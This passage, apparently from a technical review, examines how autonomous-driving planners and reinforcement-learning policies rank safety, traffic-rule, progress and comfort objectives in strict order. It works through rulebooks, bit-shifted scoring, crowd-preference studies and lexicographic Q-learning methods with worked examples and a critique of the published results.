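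One experiment shows how much the order of the rules can matter. A car travelling at 9.5 m/s can't stop in time when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards it. If one rule covers all collisions, the planner swerves into the opposite lane and hits the vehicle there, because the longer path leaves more room to brake. If collisions that are the car's own fault rank above other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. Under this strict order, the planner would choose a collision that isn't the car's fault over one that is, however much harder the impact.

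Most of the effort in building a rulebook goes into deciding on the priorities. With n rules, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, or 105 pairs. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, or 19,900 pairs. Sorting the 200 rules into a dozen groups leaves 66 pairs of groups. The original definition also compares only known outcomes, a limitation that *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) addresses.

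### One objective at a time

When the order is complete, a planner can find the best trajectory by optimising the objectives in turn:

1. Find the lowest achievable violation of the top rule.
2. Among the trajectories that achieve it, find the lowest violation of the next rule.
3. Continue down the list, keeping every earlier result as a constraint.

Optimising the rules one at a time, in order of priority, needs no weights, but it takes one optimisation per rule, and each has more constraints than the one before. Halder and colleagues tried this with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 4.9 seconds on average, against 0.38 seconds for their own method, which optimises a single score. The ratio is about 13, close to the number of rules.

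In 51.3% of the scenarios, the one-at-a-time version found no trajectory that met all the constraints. The search must have missed one, because the trajectory found at one stage always satisfies the constraints passed to the next. The tested version generates trajectories at random and discards any that break a constraint, so it can easily miss the few that qualify. A planner that kept the previous stage's trajectory as a fallback would always have one to drive, although it might do badly on the lower-ranked rules. When both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly identical.

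Exact constraints also make the planner as oversensitive to small differences as any strict order. In an example from Halder and colleagues, violations of (3.005, 100) rank as better than violations of (3.006, 2), where the first number belongs to the more important rule. A slack on each constraint would prevent this, but the designer would have to choose a slack for every rule.

### Why one score is not enough, and how rounding helps

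In general, no single number per trajectory can represent a lexicographic order on continuous values. Halder and colleagues cite the economist Gérard Debreu for this result. A planner that uses such an order therefore cannot, in general, save time by scoring each trajectory with one number and optimising only once.

Suppose the collision violation x can take any value from 0 to 1, and that for each x one trajectory has no delay and another has a delay of a minute. Suppose also that a score, with lower being better, reproduces the order. For each x, the delayed trajectory must score higher than the one with no delay, so there is a gap between their scores. The trajectory with the lower collision violation ranks better whatever the delay, so the whole gap for x = 0.3 must lie below the gap for x = 0.3001, and likewise no two gaps can overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio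 of two whole numbers), so each value of x would need its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the score can't exist.

Rounding removes the obstacle, because it leaves only a limited number of values. If collision violation and delay are both whole numbers from 0 to 7, the planner can use

score = 8 × collision + delay

and choose the trajectory with the lowest score. A collision violation of 2 with the maximum delay of 7 scores 23, while a collision violation of 3 with no delay scores 24. One step less collision violation therefore outweighs any delay. The multiplier has to be larger than the maximum delay. With 7 instead of 8, both trajectories would score 21.

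This score is a fixed weighted sum, with weights of 8 and 1. It reproduces the strict order only because the violations come in whole steps and the delay has a maximum. Averaging over uncertain outcomes allows safety to be traded for progress again, as it does with any finite penalty. For example, a 10% chance of one step of collision violation has an expected penalty of 0.8, which is less than the penalty of 1 for one step of delay.

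Coarse rounding works like a tolerance. If the planner rounds the shortfall in clearance up to whole metres, shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.9 metres both count as 1, so it compares the trajectories by the next rule. Shortfalls of 0.9 and 1.1 metres count as 1 and 2, so the planner chooses the trajectory with the smaller shortfall, however much longer it takes. The tolerance is therefore uneven, and small measurement errors near the edge of a bin can change the choice. But rounding can't produce a cycle of preferences, as a tolerance applied to each pair of trajectories can, because a trajectory's bin doesn't depend on the alternatives.

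### A planner that combines the rules into one number

Halder and colleagues built their 2026 planner on this idea. They write the rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for specifying what must happen over time, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually make progress". A computer can then measure by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates each rule.

The standard measure scores a trajectory by its worst moment. This is a problem for overtaking, because a car that leaves the lane by a metre and returns scores the same as one that leaves by a metre and stays out. Halder and colleagues therefore combine the size of a breach with how long it lasts. This requires a weight between distance and time, so each rule still contains a weight, even though there are none between rules.

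The planner then rounds each violation. Only full compliance counts as zero, and the designer divides all higher values into bins, which may differ in width. For example, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h could fall into the same bin, while exceeding it by 10 km/h could fall into a much higher one. In their traffic tests, Halder and colleagues used bins of equal width for most rules, with an open-ended top bin.

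To combine the rounded violations, the planner gives each rule its own block of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. This is called *bit-shifting*, and it generalises the multiplication by 8. In their main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Collision avoidance comes first and has two possible values (0 and 1), which takes one digit. Progress comes next, with values from 0 to 6 and three digits, and lane keeping comes last, with values from 0 to 3 and two digits. The score is therefore

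score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

where each term is a violation. The two lower blocks can never add up to more than 31, so no combination of them outweighs a collision.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a: passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| c: gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
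| e: stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| d: collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The planner picks b, which leaves the lane only as far as necessary to make progress. If lane keeping ranked above progress, the score would be 32 × collision + 8 × lane + progress. The planner would then pick e, which would score 5 compared with 9 for b, and the car would stay behind the broken-down vehicle.

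Trajectory c makes the most progress, so with exact values it would come first and the car would not return to its lane. Rounding puts the progress of a, b and c in the same bin, so the planner can choose between them by lane keeping. Halder and colleagues treat such reversals as errors to keep small, since they want to approximate the exact order, but here the rounded order gives the more sensible manoeuvre.

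### How well the planner works

A score that jumps between whole numbers has no slope for an ordinary optimiser to follow. The planner instead samples random sequences of steering and acceleration, simulates where each one leads, and shifts the next samples towards those with low scores. It does this for 20 rounds, reducing the number of samples from 1,000 in the first to 100 in the last, and returns the best trajectory it has found. Because the number of samples is finite, this may not be the best trajectory possible.

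To measure the effect of rounding, Halder and colleagues used a simple system with eight ranked rules, whose exact solution they could calculate. In one scenario with five bins per rule, the rounded solution broke the second rule more than necessary and so could keep the third, which the exact solution had to break. Across 10,000 random scenarios, the average excess violation fell as the number of bins grew. In the example scenario, once there were at least 40 bins in total, spreading them evenly over the rules worked better than giving steadily more to the higher-ranked or lower-ranked rules.

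The solver was tested on the same 10,000 scenarios. Its score was on average 0.26% above the best possible, compared with 4.13% for an earlier version. These percentages barely measure how well the solver follows the lower rules, because those rules contribute so little to the combined score. A trajectory could break the bottom rule badly and still score within a fraction of a percent of the optimum.

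The traffic tests used 12 ranked rules. Those on the vehicle's physical limits and collisions came first, followed by making way for ambulances, keeping a distance and staying in the lane, with comfort and punctuality last. In the most detailed scenario, the car has to turn left at a busy junction while an ambulance approaches from behind. It moves to the right to let the ambulance pass, returns to its lane and starts to cross. An impatient driver then cuts in, and the car brakes hard and follows. The planner modeled other vehicles as keeping their current velocity, so it could not predict the cut-in.

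On the 1,750 scenarios, Halder and colleagues compared their solver with five others that evaluated about the same number of trajectories. Its score was equal or lower in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the competitor. These figures include ties, so the share of cases in which its score was strictly lower may be much smaller.

Speed is still a problem. Each plan covers three seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, and in the junction scenario the car follows each plan for one step before making a new one. Solving takes 0.38 seconds on average, almost twice as long as that step, even on a workstation processor. A simulation can pause while the planner works, but a real car would need a faster planner or have to follow each plan for longer. The size of the score is less of a concern. Two rules that use one binary digit each and ten that use five each need 52 digits in total, which fit into an ordinary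 64-bit number. Standard software can handle the thousand digits that 200 five-digit rules would need.

In these tests, Halder and colleagues round collisions to two values, collision or no collision, although they note that finer bins are possible. If every trajectory ends in a collision, a scrape therefore ties with a crash at full speed, and the choice between them depends on a lower rule. Censi and colleagues' rule based on kinetic energy would rank the scrape as better. Halder and colleagues intend their planner for situations in which no trajectory keeps every rule. As a safeguard outside the score, they want an operator or an automatic check to approve its manoeuvres. If approval is refused, the car carries out a separate fail-safe manoeuvre designed to avoid a collision.

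### Where the order comes from

The 12-rule order ranks staying in the lane above punctuality, so the car should wait behind the broken-down vehicle, whereas in the smaller example it overtakes. Each order may be reasonable for the situation its designers had in mind. Researchers have asked people to compare trajectories to find out which priorities they prefer.

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of videos in which a simulated car handled the same situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The drivers made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. The researchers tested a 14-rule rulebook, written by experts who had not seen these data, against the judgements. The rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs, mostly because they involved a choice between clearance on the left and on the right. On the others, it agreed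 with the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time. The median driver did so 84.1% of the time, so there was limited room to do better.

Helou and colleagues also fitted a fixed weighted sum of the 14 violations to the judgements. On pairs held back from the fitting, it was right in 79.1% of cases. The rulebook, with a small decision tree to settle the pairs it left open, was right in 78.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Unlike the weights, the ranking had not been tuned to the data. The weighted sum also made a more alarming mistake by ranking hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, while 29 of 34 annotators chose the opposite, in agreement with the rulebook.

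But the crowd did not always follow a strict order. In one pair, the car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right in one option and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. The rulebook ranked the close pass as better because staying on the correct side was the higher rule, but all 14 annotators preferred the option where the car strayed slightly. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule if it is below a threshold learned from data.

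Halder and colleagues' rounding would not fix this case, because they reserve zero for full compliance. A trajectory that strays by a few centimetres would still score 1 and lose to one that scores 0. The rounding ignores small differences between two breaches, but not the difference between a small breach and none. The designer would have to relax the rule itself, which amounts to lowering its aspiration level.

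None of the study's 14 rules concerns progress, so it shows how people rank different kinds of unsafe or improper driving, but not how much delay they would accept to avoid them. The annotators judged the driving from videos, which made speed and comfort hard to assess and did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

### Learning priorities from people

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used the same judgements to adjust the order itself. They collected 19 rules, which could be arranged in more than 10³⁵ ways, and sorted them into seven groups so that only the order of the groups had to change. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress might rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. They left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data, and one fixed order of the remaining five groups matched the crowd's judgements in 80.9%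 of cases.

Chang and colleagues then kept the most safety-critical rules at the top and chose the best order of the other groups separately for each scenario, swapping groups until agreement stopped improving. Agreement rose to 86%, which they take as evidence that people's priorities depend on the context. Some of the gain probably comes from the method. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways and each scenario has only about 18 pairs, so picking the best order would improve the fit even if context made no difference. Unless the orders also predict judgements that were not used to choose them, the 86% is better read as an upper limit on agreement.

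One scenario does suggest a reason to change the order. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car, and the default rulebook makes it change lanes to restore the clearance. Most annotators wanted it to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues' method therefore ranks predictable behaviour above clearance in that scenario. They also suggest distinguishing breaches the car causes from breaches others cause, much as Censi and colleagues did for collisions. That would keep one order for all scenarios and be easier to explain to a regulator.

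How a rule measures violations can matter as well as its rank. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car to stay on the correct side of the road, instead of the whole car, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points. Other researchers learn the rules from recordings of good driving. In *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025), each learned rule consists of a condition and an expected action, such as stopping when the car approaches a stop sign.

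Asking people to choose one of two trajectories also hides cases in which they have no preference. Annotators split 60 to 40 or closer on 180 of the crowd study's pairs. Some may have had firm but opposite views, while others may have seen two faults that they could not rank. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people label a pair as incomparable, and infer several utilities from the answers instead of one. But they prove that, with several objectives, no model that treats incomparability properly gives a convex fitting problem, so a standard optimiser may settle on an estimate that is not the best. Their method is not specific to driving, but it would suit a rulebook, in which two rules can remain unranked until somebody has a reason to put one first.

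## Training a driving policy on ordered objectives

A planner such as the one by Halder and colleagues compares thousands of trajectories for each decision, which makes it hard to decide fast enough in traffic. With a trained policy, most of the computation happens beforehand, as the policy learns from many simulated or recorded trips. On the road, the vehicle only has to run a neural network once per decision. To put safety before progress, the designer now has to build that priority into the training.

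A reinforcement-learning program tries to collect as much reward as it can over a whole trip. Many methods do this by estimating a *Q-value*, Q(x, a), which is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in situation x and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor β for each step. After every step, the program moves its old estimate towards

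r + β · (highest Q-value in the next situation)

where r is the reward it has just received. If r is 2, β is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 10, the estimate moves towards 11. Repeated updates carry information backwards through the trip, so if pulling out often leads to a crash three seconds later, pulling out gets a low value. Traffic has too many situations to list in a table, so a neural network, called a *deep Q-network*, estimates the values.

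### One value for each objective

*Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*, which dates back to 1998 work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, gives each objective its own reward and Q-value. The program then chooses an action by the clipped comparison, using Q-values, the action's expected total rewards for the rest of the trip, in place of utilities. Suppose a crash earns −1 and ends the trip, nothing else affects safety, and β is 1. An action's safety value is then the probability of a later crash with a minus sign, so a level of −0.01 allows a crash risk of up to 1%.

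A 1% threshold does not limit the risk of the whole trip to 1%, though. The safety value assumes that the car will act as safely as possible from the next decision onwards, but at that decision the car can take another 1% risk. If pulling out early at a junction adds a 1% risk and waiting adds none, every early turn meets the threshold, and ten of them carry a combined risk of 9.6%. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies chosen this way can be arbitrarily bad, even when some policy would meet the threshold everywhere.

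### Three faults in the learning

The usual update works because rewards add up, so a trip is worth the reward now plus the value of the rest. Values capped at a level do not add up this way, as Dornheim explains for nonlinear scores in general. The 1998 method nevertheless stores the capped values and learns from them. Suppose the level is 5, and passing close to a parked van loses 3 safety points but leads to a situation worth 10. Without a discount, the total is −3 + 10 = 7, which meets the level. But the program has stored the 10 as a 5, so it calculates −3 + 5 = 2 and rejects the action.

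Randomness in the outcomes makes the error larger. The program learns from one outcome at a time, so it clips each outcome before averaging, which gives a lower result than clipping the average. Both errors make an acceptable action look worse than it is.

Noise in the network's estimates can also leave stored values too low. Suppose the level is −0.2 and every sensible action in a safe situation has a stored value of −0.2. Clipping removes any overestimate, but an underestimate remains and can spread to earlier situations. Li and Czarnecki calculate that the update can tolerate an underestimate of up to 0.022 with β at 0.9, but only 0.002 with β at 0.99. In practice, they found the estimates far less precise than the smaller margin requires.

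Storing the full values and clipping them only when choosing an action avoids both faults, but the program still does not count rewards it has already received. Suppose a car may lose at most 3 safety points on a trip and has already lost 2.5 by passing cyclists too closely. Another close pass would lose 1 more point. The program allows the pass because 1 is within the limit, even though the total would then be 3.5. Tercan and Prabhu credit this finding to Vamplew and colleagues (2011). A designer could include the points already lost in the program's description of the situation, but the program would then have many more situations to learn.

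For this reason, Dornheim restricts the method to tasks that end and in which rewards for the objectives with levels come only at the end. A penalty for a crash that ends the trip meets this condition, but penalties for clearance, speeding and harsh braking do not, because they are given during the trip.

### A maze in which no level works

Tercan and Prabhu found a case that fails even though the first objective earns its reward only at the end. In a small maze, the goal is two steps from the start, but the direct route crosses a bad tile. A detour avoids the tile and takes four steps. Reaching the goal is the first objective and avoiding bad tiles the second, so the program ought to take the detour. With a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and β at 0.9, the exact values for the first objective are:

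| Position | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go straight over the bad tile | 90 |
| Start | Begin the detour | 72.9 |
| Last tile before the goal | Enter the goal | 100 |
| Last tile before the goal | Push against the wall and stay | 90 |

The program considers the detour only if the level is at most 72.9. But on the last tile, staying is worth 90 and also avoids the bad tiles, so the program enters the goal only if the level is above 90. No single level meets both conditions. Without a discount, all four values are 100 and nothing makes the program finish.

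A slack fails too, because it would have to be at least 17.1 at the start and less than 10 on the last tile. Tercan and Prabhu show that a slack can work here only if β is below about 0.62. A reward ten steps away would then keep less than 1% of its value, which is too little for a vehicle that has to plan ahead.

A car that ranks safety first and progress last mostly avoids this problem, because the progress objective still favours moving towards its destination. The problem returns when comfort ranks below progress, as in the order Sarkar and colleagues suggest. Standing still is the most comfortable action, and a car that is allowed to lose two seconds for a smoother ride can lose another two at each later decision.

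### Changing the policy directly

To repair this, Tercan and Prabhu dispense with Q-values and adjust the policy network itself. The *gradient* of an objective is the direction in which small changes to the network's parameters raise that objective fastest. Their program drives a whole episode, adds up the rewards for each objective, and then updates the network as follows:

1. Find the most important objective that is still below its level, or take the last objective if all the others have reached theirs.
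2. Calculate its gradient.
3. If following that gradient would lower a more important objective, turn the direction until it no longer does.
4. Stop if no such direction exists.

A network with only two parameters might have a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a progress gradient of (−1, 1). Following the progress gradient would reduce safety. Removing the part that opposes safety leaves (0, 1), which raises progress and, for a tiny step, leaves safety unchanged. Real steps are larger, and they reduce safety where it curves downwards. Tercan and Prabhu therefore turn the direction slightly further towards the safety gradient. A turn of two degrees changes (0, 1) to about (0.03, 0.96).

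This method avoids the earlier faults because the levels apply to the total for the whole episode, including rewards already received, and the updates use no clipped values. The basic method protects all the safety gained so far, even the part above the level. An optional setting allows an objective's value to fall as far as its level, which is closer to satisficing.

The repair works only some of the time. On a type of maze where Q-learning fails, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. On another maze, which included penalties, 7 of 10 runs did. Tercan and Prabhu prove that each step makes progress without harming higher-priority objectives, but only if the steps are small and the objectives are concave. A neural network's objectives are generally not concave.

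*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar projection without levels. At each update, it looks for the direction closest to the least important objective's gradient that lowers none of the other objectives. Always using the full list could leave an important objective stuck at a poor value, because the update only has to avoid making it worse. The method therefore draws a random number N before each update and trains only the N most important objectives.

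Qiu and colleagues tested their method on a flat map, where a simulated agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. After a million steps, the agent trained with their method did all three. Tercan and Prabhu's method, another rival method and a version without the random draw all scored higher on reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. When Qiu and colleagues added a second goal and swapped the priorities of the two goals, the agent went round the other side of the obstacle.

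They blame the poor result of Tercan and Prabhu's method on the difficulty of choosing levels without prior knowledge. The complaint is fair, but removing the levels brings back a strict order, in which a car may not give up even surplus safety for progress. The map also had no traffic, so the experiment provides little evidence about driving.

### Four objectives in a traffic simulator

Li and Czarnecki's study, which they presented at a conference in 2019, was an early test of ordered Q-learning on urban driving. They trained a simulated car to cross a junction between a major and a minor road, with these objectives in order:

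1. **Valid lane changes.** A hand-written rule forbids changing into a lane that does not exist, or changing lanes inside the junction.
2. **Safety.** The car earns −1 for a collision, or when the time to collision is under 3 seconds and falling.
3. **Traffic rules.** The car loses points for failing to yield, for being in the wrong lane and for not proceeding when it has priority.
4. **Comfort and speed.** Another hand-written rule favours gentle acceleration up to the speed limit.

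Because the learned values were so inaccurate, Li and Czarnecki replaced the fixed level with a slack. During training, the car could take any action whose safety value was within 0.2 of the best. If a crash were the only penalty, this would allow roughly 20 percentage points of extra crash risk in a single decision. They also proved that the total loss is at most the slack divided by 1 − β, which is 2 when β is 0.9 and 20 when β is 0.99. The penalty for one crash is only 1, so the limit is too loose to be useful at these settings.

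After training, they adjusted the safety slack by hand and tested each model on 1,000 random episodes:

| Model | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ordered objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordered objectives, changed network | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Both of the lower rows use ordering, so the last improvement came from a change to the network. The changed network estimates the danger from each nearby vehicle separately, for up to 32 vehicles, and takes the worst estimate as the safety value. It needed about 500,000 training steps to reach a good policy, compared with 3 million for the ordinary ordered version, and had a collision rate of 3.5% on a ring road it had not been trained on. The same change might also have helped a car trained on a weighted reward, but Li and Czarnecki did not try it.

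The drop from 32.9% to 10.9% is better evidence for ordering. Running out of time counted as a failure to yield, and those failures also fell, so the car did not achieve the drop by parking. But the ordered version also had hand-written rules for two objectives and a separate network for the traffic rules, which may explain part of the improvement.

The weighted reward was also a weak baseline. At one stage, the car trained on it learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait for all the traffic to clear. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights and saw no significant improvement, but they did not search systematically and acknowledge that good weights might exist. Testing each new set of weights meant retraining the car, and the main weighted model had trained for 30 hours. But they could change the safety slack after training, which is an advantage of keeping the values separate.

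Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021), in *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to a car among up to 30 pedestrians. Their two versions with ordered objectives avoided collisions in every test episode, while two versions with a single reward did so in 96% to 98%. But each percentage comes from only 100 episodes, so by the 3/n rule, the ordered versions' true collision rate could still be as high as 3%. That is too few episodes to distinguish them from the better single-reward version.

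The single reward was also a poor choice. Deshpande and colleagues added the safety and speed rewards together. The car lost 4 points for a collision and 1 point for each step it stood still, so waiting four steps lost it as many points as hitting a pedestrian.

### Crowded junctions without traffic lights

Abouelazm and colleagues (2026) test ordered objectives on a harder task. In the CARLA driving simulator, their car has a camera and a laser scanner and must cross junctions without traffic lights. Its objectives, in order of priority, are safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Safety covers collisions and leaving the road, while risk covers clearance and other signs that a collision is becoming likely.

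The Pr-IQN method estimates a distribution of future rewards for each action and objective, instead of an average. It builds an ideal distribution by taking the best value among the actions at each point, from the worst outcomes to the best. It then scores each action by its average shortfall from this ideal. Two actions tie if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance, and the method then uses the next objective to choose between them.

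In the following example, each third of the outcomes is equally likely:

| Action | Worst third | Middle third | Best third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gamble | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Ideal | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

The steady action falls short of the ideal by 0, 1 and 1, and the gamble by 2, 0 and 0. Both shortfalls average 0.67, so the actions tie, even though the gamble's worst outcome is much worse.

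The tie follows from the method's formulas. The ideal is never below any action, so an action's average shortfall equals the ideal's average minus the action's average. Subtracting one action's score from another's cancels the ideal's average and leaves the difference between the two actions' averages. The comparison therefore ranks actions by average reward, after rescaling, although Abouelazm and colleagues present it as keeping the full distribution. A vehicle that has to avoid rare disasters would need an additional test for its worst outcomes.

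This does not undermine their evidence for ordering, which comes from junctions the car had not seen in training. In the heaviest traffic, the results were:

| Policy | Collisions | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 53.8% | 43.4% |
| Weighted sum, several networks combined | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Separate values, averaged | 60.4% | 39.1% |
| Ordered, tolerance 0.4 | 51.2% | 45.5% |
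| Ordered, tolerance 0.2 | 35.3% | 63.7% |
| Ordered only when choosing actions, tolerance 0.2 | 33.5% | 61.2% |

With a tolerance of 0.2, ordering the objectives reduced collisions and increased successful crossings. Extra caution alone can't explain both results, because a car that only waited more would complete fewer crossings. Learning separate values can't explain them either, because averaging those values gave worse results than the ordinary weighted sum.

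The last two rows differ in how the car learned. In the full method, the car updates each objective on the assumption that its next action will respect the higher priorities. In the other version, it updates each objective as if that objective alone would determine the next action, and applies the order only when it picks an action. That version had fewer collisions at all three traffic densities in the study. But in the heaviest traffic, about 4% of its trips ended without a success, a collision or a departure from the road, probably because some cars got stuck. The figure for the full method was less than 1%.

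Abouelazm and colleagues call the full method their best configuration because it has a higher success rate. A designer who ranked safety first would have chosen the other configuration, which had fewer collisions, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

A car that crashes in 35.3% of its crossings is far from ready for public roads. That rate is about 700,000 times the limit calculated earlier from the European guideline, which was one crash in two million contested manoeuvres. The simulated traffic was deliberately difficult, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but no plausible correction would close it.

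### Learning from recorded trips

The methods described so far learn by crashing, which is acceptable only in a simulator. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a policy entirely from recorded data. In the first phase, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions that led to less danger than usual. In the second, it learns to earn more reward while staying close to the recorded behaviour.

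To keep the second phase from undoing the first, it includes a penalty for danger. With the settings in the paper, the policy imitates each recorded action with a strength of

exp(extra reward − λ · extra danger)

where "extra" means compared with what is usual in that situation. The multiplier λ rises while the estimated danger is above a set limit, and falls towards zero while it is below.

For any given λ, this is a weighted sum of reward and danger. If λ is 3, an action with 1 unit of extra danger and 5 of extra reward gets a strength of e², about 7.4, compared with 1 for an average action. The policy therefore learns to favour the dangerous action because its extra reward outweighs the penalty for danger. The adjustable multiplier λ should eventually grow large enough to prevent this, but its adjustment depends on an estimate of danger from the recordings, because the policy does not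 drive during training.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy from the first phase can exceed the danger limit, and this bound halves when the amount of data quadruples. For the policy from the second phase, which the vehicle would use, they bound only the loss of reward and assume that the policy keeps the safety it learned in the first phase. The bounds also require recordings that cover whatever the new policy might do, which they admit is hard to check.

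The driving experiment used recordings from the MetaDrive simulator and considered two dangers, crashes and speeding. With crashes ranked first, training reduced the crash cost, then the speeding cost, and then raised the reward while keeping both costs within their limits. With speeding ranked first, training reduced the speeding cost before the crash cost. The study reports these results as curves of normalised cost, so it gives no collision rate to compare with those from the other experiments.

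They also trained policies on a fixed weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on speeding and weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 on crashes. None met the limits reliably, and higher crash weights did not consistently reduce crashes. A policy that maximised the weighted sum could not crash more when the crash weight rose, so the training must have failed to find the best policy for at least some of these weights. The sweep shows that large fixed penalties are hard to learn from, much as Knox and colleagues warned.

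This result does not show that training needs a separate safety phase. To test that, Yang and colleagues could have trained a policy on the second phase alone, with its adjustable multiplier. If that policy had also met the limits, the multiplier would explain why the limits were met.

LexiSafe stayed within the danger limit on all 12 simulated robot tasks and behaved much like a satisficer. On one group of tasks, it used an average of 65% of the permitted danger and earned an average reward of 0.79. FISOR, a more cautious method, used 14% and earned 0.46.

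### Noisy values, caution and tuning

A strict order is even less practical for a learned policy than for a planner. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that it can make the policy so cautious that the car stays stationary. Random errors in the network's safety estimates cause a second problem. If nine actions are equally safe, even small errors mean that their estimates will almost never tie. The policy then chooses whichever action looks safest, which is the one with the most progress only one time in nine.

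A tolerance has to be large enough to cover such errors but too small to hide a real danger. In the junction experiment, the size of the tolerance mattered more than whether the objectives were ordered or weighted. With a tolerance of 0.4, the ordered car crashed slightly more often than the better of the two weighted cars, and reducing the tolerance to 0.2 cut its collisions by almost a third. Abouelazm and colleagues report no smaller values, so it is unclear at what tolerance the car would become too cautious. The tolerance applies to rescaled estimates, and a designer can't easily translate it into metres or a probability of crashing.

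They set the weights for the weighted cars with a formula from earlier work and report no comparable search for better ones. The ordered method therefore had two chances to find a good setting, compared with one for the weighted sum. Li and Czarnecki's comparison is similarly uneven because they fine-tuned the safety slack after training but could not do the same with the weights.

A fairer experiment would use the same network and the same number of settings and training runs for both rules. The researchers would vary the crash weight for one car and the tolerance or level for the other, then plot collisions against completed trips for every setting. If the ordered car had fewer collisions at each completion rate, ordering would produce better driving. If the two curves coincided, the advantage of ordering would be that designers find a good setting sooner, which could still save them many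 30-hour training runs.
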